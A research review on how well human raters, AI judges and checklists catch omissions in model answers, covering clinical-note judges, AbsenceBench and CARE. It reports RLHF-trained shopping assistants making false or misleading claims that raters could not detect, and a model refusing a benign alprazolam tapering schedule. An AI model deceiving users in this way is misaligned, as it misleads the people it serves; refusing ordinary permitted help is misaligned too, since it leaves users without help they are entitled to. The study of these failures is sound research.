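Answers can get shorter when a model is trained on a checklist. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model on checklist items that tested whether it followed instructions. The average checklist score on 81 prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average length fell by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. A checklist for following instructions may reward keeping to a word limit, whereas a medical one mostly rewards adding information.

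### Changing what raters know

None of these studies directly tests whether human raters' failure to notice omissions makes trained models omit more. Singhal and colleagues measured length, and Wen and colleagues measured wrong answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models but trained no language model with them, and Mahmoud and colleagues varied an LLM judge. A direct test would have two groups of people rate the same answers, give only one group a checklist, train a model on each set of ratings, and count the omissions in both models' answers.

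In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer by varying what raters knew. They trained small Llama models as shopping assistants that could see a table of each product's features, which was hidden from the customer. In one condition, a simulated customer rated the assistant straight after the conversation. In the other, the customer first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met their needs. Seeing the outcome should help a rater discover both false claims and omissions.

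Two hundred people then used the trained assistants. Immediately after the conversation, average satisfaction was almost the same, 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained on delayed ratings. Once people learned whether their purchase met their needs, average satisfaction fell to 2.65 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings but was 3.71 for the other. With the assistant trained on immediate ratings, 64 percent of people regretted their decision, compared with 23 percent with the other.

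This is good evidence that what raters know affects what a model learns, but it doesn't isolate the effect on omissions. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had the required screen resolution. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the result a theoretical basis by showing that RLHF can lead to deceptive behaviour when raters see only part of what an AI system did.

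*Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), shows how a missing caveat can turn into an unsupported claim. They tested the shopping assistants on cases where the table didn't say whether a product had the feature the customer wanted. The Llama-3-8B assistant said that this was unknown in 62.3 percent of cases before RLHF and in only 9.7 percent afterwards. The share of cases in which it claimed that the product had the feature rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

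### Causes other than ratings

A model can leave things out for reasons unrelated to raters, such as the instructions a company adds to its product. When Liang and colleagues told several models to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's, misleading partial truths became more common without any further training. Telling a model that the user likes short answers can also cause omissions, as it did in *Remembered as Brief*.

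Medical disclaimers nearly disappeared from model answers between 2022 and 2025. Training on ratings could explain this, because boilerplate makes answers less pleasant to read and few raters would miss it. But developers may instead have removed the disclaimers deliberately, perhaps because they decided users were tired of them. Training a model to be cautious can also cause omissions, as when Claude Opus refused to give a schedule for tapering off alprazolam.

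Before RLHF, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. If the examples are short or leave out warnings, the model will probably write answers like them. In the study by Singhal and colleagues, the model's answers to WebGPT questions were about 100 tokens long after this stage, and RLHF then more than doubled their length. The preference ratings used for RLHF therefore didn't cause any omissions in the 100-token answers.

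## Can AI reviewers and checklists find what raters miss?

If raters overlook omissions, developers can ask an AI to report what an answer lacks, show the AI's findings to a human rater, or give the rater a checklist written in advance. All three shift some of the search for missing items from the rater to the AI or the checklist's author, so they help only if that AI or author is better at finding them.

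### AI reviewers of clinical notes

The most detailed test of AI reviewers is by Fox and colleagues, who made 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair consisted of an intact note and a copy with one planted flaw. In 298 pairs the flaw was an omission, such as a missing drug allergy. In the other 202 it was a commission error, a fact the researchers had added or altered. An LLM judge assessed each note against the consultation transcript, without seeing the other note in the pair.

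The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, covering every combination of three choices: whether to ask only about accuracy or also about completeness, whether to request a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or combine eight attempts.

Their main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the intact one, counting ties as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5. The best version scored the flawed note lower in 43 percent of omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41 percent, for a paired discrimination of about 0.63. The table shows four of the eight versions, tested on 495 of the pairs.

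| What the judge had to do | Paired discrimination, commission errors | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check accuracy, yes or no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Check accuracy and completeness, yes or no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Check accuracy, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Check accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

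Across all eight versions, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for commission errors and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The four versions that included a question about completeness still reached only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, so the lack of such a question in the other four doesn't explain the gap. Trivial omissions don't explain it either, since the best version scored only 0.68 on the omissions graded critical. This is strong evidence that AI reviewers are worse at detecting omissions than commission errors, a difference that the physicians who reviewed patient messages did not clearly show.

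Paired discrimination makes a judge look more useful than it is, because in ordinary use nobody has an intact copy of the note for comparison. The judge has to flag or pass each note on its own, so its detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. The judge that was asked a yes-or-no question about completeness flagged 40 percent of the notes with an omission and 32 percent of the intact ones. Another judge in the study flagged about 99 percent of both.

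Rewording the question helped a little. The team's production judge had an instruction that omissions are not errors, and deleting it did not help. Adding a request to report omissions raised the detection rate from 13 to 26 percent and left the false-alarm rate at 12 percent.

### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues got better results by having the judge check for specific facts instead of asking it whether anything was missing. First, a model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second model removes doubtful and repeated facts and grades the rest by importance, which leaves about 38 per note. The judge then decides whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This method caught 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent.

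A program that improves prompts by trial and error produced much the same procedure. Its prompt has the judge list the transcript's facts and check them all in one response. When the researchers let the judge reason, it caught 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2 percent. This single-response method costs about a tenth as much per note as the longer one, but it produces only a score, while the longer one names the missing fact.

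To see the difference from ordinary judges, suppose 150 notes in a batch of 1,000 have an omission, close to the share in the census of commercial scribes.

| Reviewer | Notes with an omission flagged, out of 150 | Intact notes flagged, out of 850 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, once | 60 | 270 | 18% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 12 | 55 | 18% |
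| Separate check of each fact | 37 | 23 | 62% |
| List and check in one response | 55 | 53 | 51% |

Flags placed at random would be right 15 percent of the time, so the ordinary judges do barely better than chance. The methods that use a list do much better but still miss most omissions.

Giving the judge a list of facts explains only about a third of the improvement. On a subset of the pairs, paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63 when the judge received the list but still gave one overall score, and to 0.79 when it gave a separate verdict on each fact.

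A single omission barely lowers an overall score, because a note that lacks one of 38 facts still contains 97 percent of them. Fox and colleagues compared two ways of using the same verdicts at a false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent. Averaging the verdicts into one score caught 7.6 percent of the notes with an omission, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6 percent. If a person works through a long checklist and then gives one rating, that rating could hide an omission in the same way.

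Both methods missed most deletions when the note still stated the deleted fact elsewhere. In 57 pairs, the researchers had removed a fact only from its main place, for example by deleting an examination finding that the doctor still cited in the conclusions. The separate checks flagged none of these notes, and the single response flagged four.

Whether these count as omissions is debatable, since the note still contains the information. Fox and colleagues reply that the restatement was nearly always under a different heading, so a doctor who reads only the relevant section would miss it. Without these 57 pairs, the detection rates would be about 31 percent for the separate checks and 44 percent for the single response.

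The main methodological worry is that the researchers built the test in much the same way as their solution, by listing facts from a transcript. They respond that a simpler recipe with different prompts had similar paired discrimination. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the separate checks and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the separate checks every time, but the physician was a co-author. Fox works for Composo, an AI evaluation company that could benefit from a finding that ordinary judges are inadequate. However, the team's own production judge also did badly, and they have released the notes, prompts and judgements for others to check.

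The detection and false-alarm rates also changed on real notes. Among 261 notes from commercial scribes, the separate checks flagged 52 percent of those with a verified omission and 22 percent of those that an AI panel had cleared. The single response flagged 85 percent and 44 percent, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions, because the panel was strict about what counted as an omission. After the researchers reset the threshold for the single response, it caught 32 percent at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Anyone who uses such a reviewer has to calibrate it on their own notes.

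### Do newer models notice more?

The ordinary judges in the main experiment answered without extended reasoning, which may understate what AI reviewers can do. When Fox and colleagues let one of them reason at length, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. It also improved on commission errors, so the gap between the two error types did not close. A Google model did better than the main judge with an ordinary prompt, catching about 20 percent of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 1 to 4 percent.

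AbsenceBench, the 2025 benchmark by Fu and colleagues, poses an easier problem. The model sees an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and has to list the missing lines. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that the model names (recall) with the share of named lines that really are missing (precision):

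F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If ten lines are missing and a model names eight lines, six of them correctly, its precision is 75 percent, its recall is 60 percent and its F1 is about 67 percent. Naming every line in the original would give perfect recall but very low precision.

The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 percent. When three of the models had to find inserted lines instead of missing ones, they scored about 99 percent on the poems and at least 86 percent on the code. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a bad sign for using them to find a single missing warning.

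Fu and colleagues suspect that these models miss omissions because attention, the mechanism they use to relate parts of a text to one another, has nothing to attend to in a gap. Scores rose by 35.7 percent on average when a marker was put wherever a line was missing. A reviewer of a real answer can't add these markers without already knowing where the gaps are.

A later model has nearly solved two of the three tasks. In *Croissant Tasks* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 percent on the poems and 100 percent on the number sequences, compared with the 2025 bests of 87.3 and 96.0. On the code changes, it scored 23 percent with one version of the evaluation program and 45 percent with another, compared with a 2025 best of 40 percent. These scores show little sign of progress on that task and depend heavily on how researchers run the test.

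Chen and colleagues gave AI reviewers lists of words that share a given meaning and asked for corrections, with no original list for comparison. Some lists had two correct words removed, and others had two wrong words added. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters found 10 and 15 percent of the missing words, but 71 and 86 percent of the wrong ones. A model with 72 billion parameters found 37.5 percent of the missing words, partly by suggesting many more words. When nothing was missing, it added an average of more than five words per list, while the smaller models added about one.

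GPT-5.1, a stronger model, found 57 percent of the missing words but also proposed additions to 84 percent of the intact lists. Some of those additions may have been right, because the dictionary that supplied the correct words is incomplete.

Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with clear rules, such as picking every word with a double letter from a list of 15. GPT-5.1 restored 64 percent of the missing words and added something to 54 percent of the intact lists. They subtracted the second figure from the first and concluded that the model's success rate on omissions was indistinguishable from its false alarm rate. This comparison is rather harsh, since any added word counts as a false alarm but only the particular missing word counts as a success. Still, an addition from this reviewer would give a user little reason to believe that the list had been incomplete.

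Newer models have become much better at comparing two texts, and somewhat better at finding omissions when they have to work out what should have been included. None of these studies tested the strongest current models, so today's AI reviewers may detect more omissions than these results show.

### AI flags for human reviewers

An AI reviewer that misses many omissions could still help a person who misses different ones. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical summaries in *CARE*. Their system scores each source sentence on how important it is and how likely the summary is to omit it, then highlights the sentences that score high enough on both.

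Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents. The researchers randomly assigned 37 of the 75 reviews to include the system's flags and the other 38 to have none. In both conditions, the clinicians highlighted important source sentences that were missing from the summary and then edited the summary. A language model had determined which omissions were real.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
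| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or the system flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

In the 79.0 percent figure, an omission counts as covered if the system flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own detection rate rose by about 10 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.08). Without flags, one of the three clinicians found 70 percent of the omissions and another found only 20 percent.

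These detection rates came with many false alarms. By the study's standard, only 15 percent of the sentences that clinicians highlighted without the system's flags were real omissions, and only 18 percent of the system's flags were. Unaided clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per document, or about 36 percent of the source if the documents were of typical length for their two collections. At that rate, highlighting at random would have found roughly 36 percent of the omissions, and the clinicians did not do much better, at 50.4 percent. The system flagged about 29 percent of the source and caught 56.7 percent of the omissions.

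The flags also made no measurable difference to the finished summaries. In an automated check of 70 edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. One clinician said they rewrote most summaries from scratch. The study had only three clinicians, all of whom co-wrote the paper. It suggests that flags can bring more omissions to a reviewer's attention, but not that they lead to more complete summaries.

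In the study by Saunders and colleagues, AI criticisms did help raters report more of the planted flaws themselves. Together, the two studies suggest that even unreliable AI help is worthwhile if people have time to reject the bad suggestions.

### What a checklist's author doesn't think of

Experts can also do the searching themselves by writing a checklist, as physicians did for the HealthBench benchmark. They write one checklist per question, and raters can use it for any number of answers. If the experts write it before seeing an answer, that answer can't influence their idea of what matters. The description of the bicycle influenced Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' students in this way.

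The list will lack whatever its author didn't think of, and Chen and colleagues give a general argument that no amount of checking can rule this out. Suppose a pharmacist lists four points that the ibuprofen answer needs. The answer may also need a warning about kidney disease, but checking the four listed points gives the same results whether it does or not. The argument applies to people as much as to machines. It shows that nobody can certify a list as complete this way, but someone could still notice a gap in it.

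How much this matters depends on the share of needed items that are on the list. A rater who relies entirely on a checklist has a detection rate of about

share of needed items on the list × share of the listed gaps that the rater confirms.

Suppose one expert thinks of a quarter of the needed caveats, as in the rough calculation from the cancer papers. If raters confirm 90 percent of the gaps on the expert's list, the raters detect about 23 percent of the missing caveats. That is no better than the expert would have done alone, but crowdworkers can now do it using the list. If three such experts pool their lists and cover 58 percent of the caveats, the detection rate rises to about 52 percent. Pooling lists is therefore a good but incomplete reply to the objection.

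Raters can also look for omissions beyond the list. The clinicians in the *CARE* study kept searching and found 22.3 percent of the omissions beyond those the system had flagged. A list might still discourage this search, because people who saw the pruned fault tree in the Fischhoff experiment largely failed to allow for its missing branches.

Using a language model to write the list is cheaper, but the list may be less complete. Chen and colleagues found that models are much better at judging whether an item belongs on a list than at producing the whole list. Ten pooled attempts by the same model contained at most 55 percent of the correct items. Those models were older and smaller, and they answered without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's F1 from 67 to 98 percent on lists defined by a simple rule about double letters. But when models had to write tests for a computer program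 from a description, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 and not GPT-5.1. Choosing what a good medical answer needs seems more like writing those tests than like applying a simple rule.

A checklist can also require too much. The judge that flagged about 99 percent of all notes was checking about 62 facts per consultation, more than any real note contains. One way to catch this is to try the checklist on an answer known to be good. Chen and colleagues did this with program tests written by AI, discarding any set of tests that rejected a correct program. Only 5 to 39 percent of the sets passed, but those wrongly rejected at most about 5 percent of other correct programs, compared with 58 to 92 percent before the filtering. This check doesn't detect missing requirements, so a checklist that passes it may still lack the warfarin warning.

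### Does a checklist reward listing everything?

Another objection is that checklists favour answers that mention as much as possible. The physician allenlimd raises it in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, which criticises a 2026 study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues. In that study, an AI model scored 89 percent on patient-management cases, while physicians had scored 34 percent. One question, about unintended weight loss, offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. An abdominal scan and screening for food insecurity each earned one point.

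If a checklist has no penalties, suggesting another test can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose a doctor orders eight tests, all on the checklist, and an AI suggests 40, of which 16 are on it. At one point per listed test, the AI wins by 16 to 8, though its other 24 suggestions may be useless or harmful. If each unlisted test loses half a point, the doctor wins by 8 to 4 with the same answers.

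In support of this explanation, allenlimd notes that the AI's lead was smaller or absent in experiments that called for focused judgement, such as identifying diagnoses too dangerous to miss. But those experiments also differed in other ways, and the physicians' 34 percent came from an earlier study with different graders, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of the 55-point gap the scoring rule caused.

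The objection is strong against using a checklist score to measure overall quality, but much weaker against using a checklist to find omissions. An answer that covers more of the needed items omits less, even if it is tiresome to read. A developer can report completeness and excess separately, or add items that lose points, as Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did by having experts identify harmful options as well as essential ones. Penalizing only listed harms avoids penalizing harmless extra detail, but the list of harms may also be incomplete.

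Weighting items by importance would also help, since missing a bleeding risk is worse than missing advice about heat packs. In the experiment by Fox and colleagues, flagging a note when any fact of critical or middling importance was missing raised the detection rate to 59 percent, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 36 percent. Their method's low false-alarm rate therefore depended on deciding in advance which facts were critical.

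### Why a source document helps

Fox and colleagues could list the facts a note needed because each was in the consultation transcript. In one check, their system recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations. When a summary has a source, the search for omissions is finite, because a reviewer who reads the whole source has seen everything the summary could have left out.

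The reviewer still has to decide which facts matter. Two AI models that graded the importance of the same facts without written rules agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa = 0.18). Another pair of models, which had written rules, reached a kappa of 0.66.

Long source documents are also a problem. Bedi and colleagues set their system to miss at most 15 percent of omissions on average. To meet that limit, it had to highlight 26 to 29 percent of the source for short radiology reports and consultations. For longer hospital records and research articles, it had to highlight 62 to 72 percent, which saves the reader little work.

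Open advice has no such source. The man with the sore back gave only his question, and no document lists everything a good reply to him needs. A package leaflet covers ibuprofen's risks, but a rater has to know that the leaflet is relevant, and it doesn't cover which other painkiller suits someone on warfarin. Developers could pay experts to write and pool checklists for common questions, but an expert would have to write a new list for each of the many questions that only one person asks.

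General rules could close part of this gap. Chen and colleagues found that a small model listed the words that fit a rule with an F1 of only 26 percent, but wrote a correct program for applying the same rule almost every time. Developers might similarly give raters a rule such as "the answer must address every medicine the user mentions". A rater who has never heard of the bleeding risk could then see that the ibuprofen answer omits warfarin. None of these studies tested such rules with human raters, and this rule would not reveal a missing warning about kidney disease if the man hadn't mentioned his kidneys.
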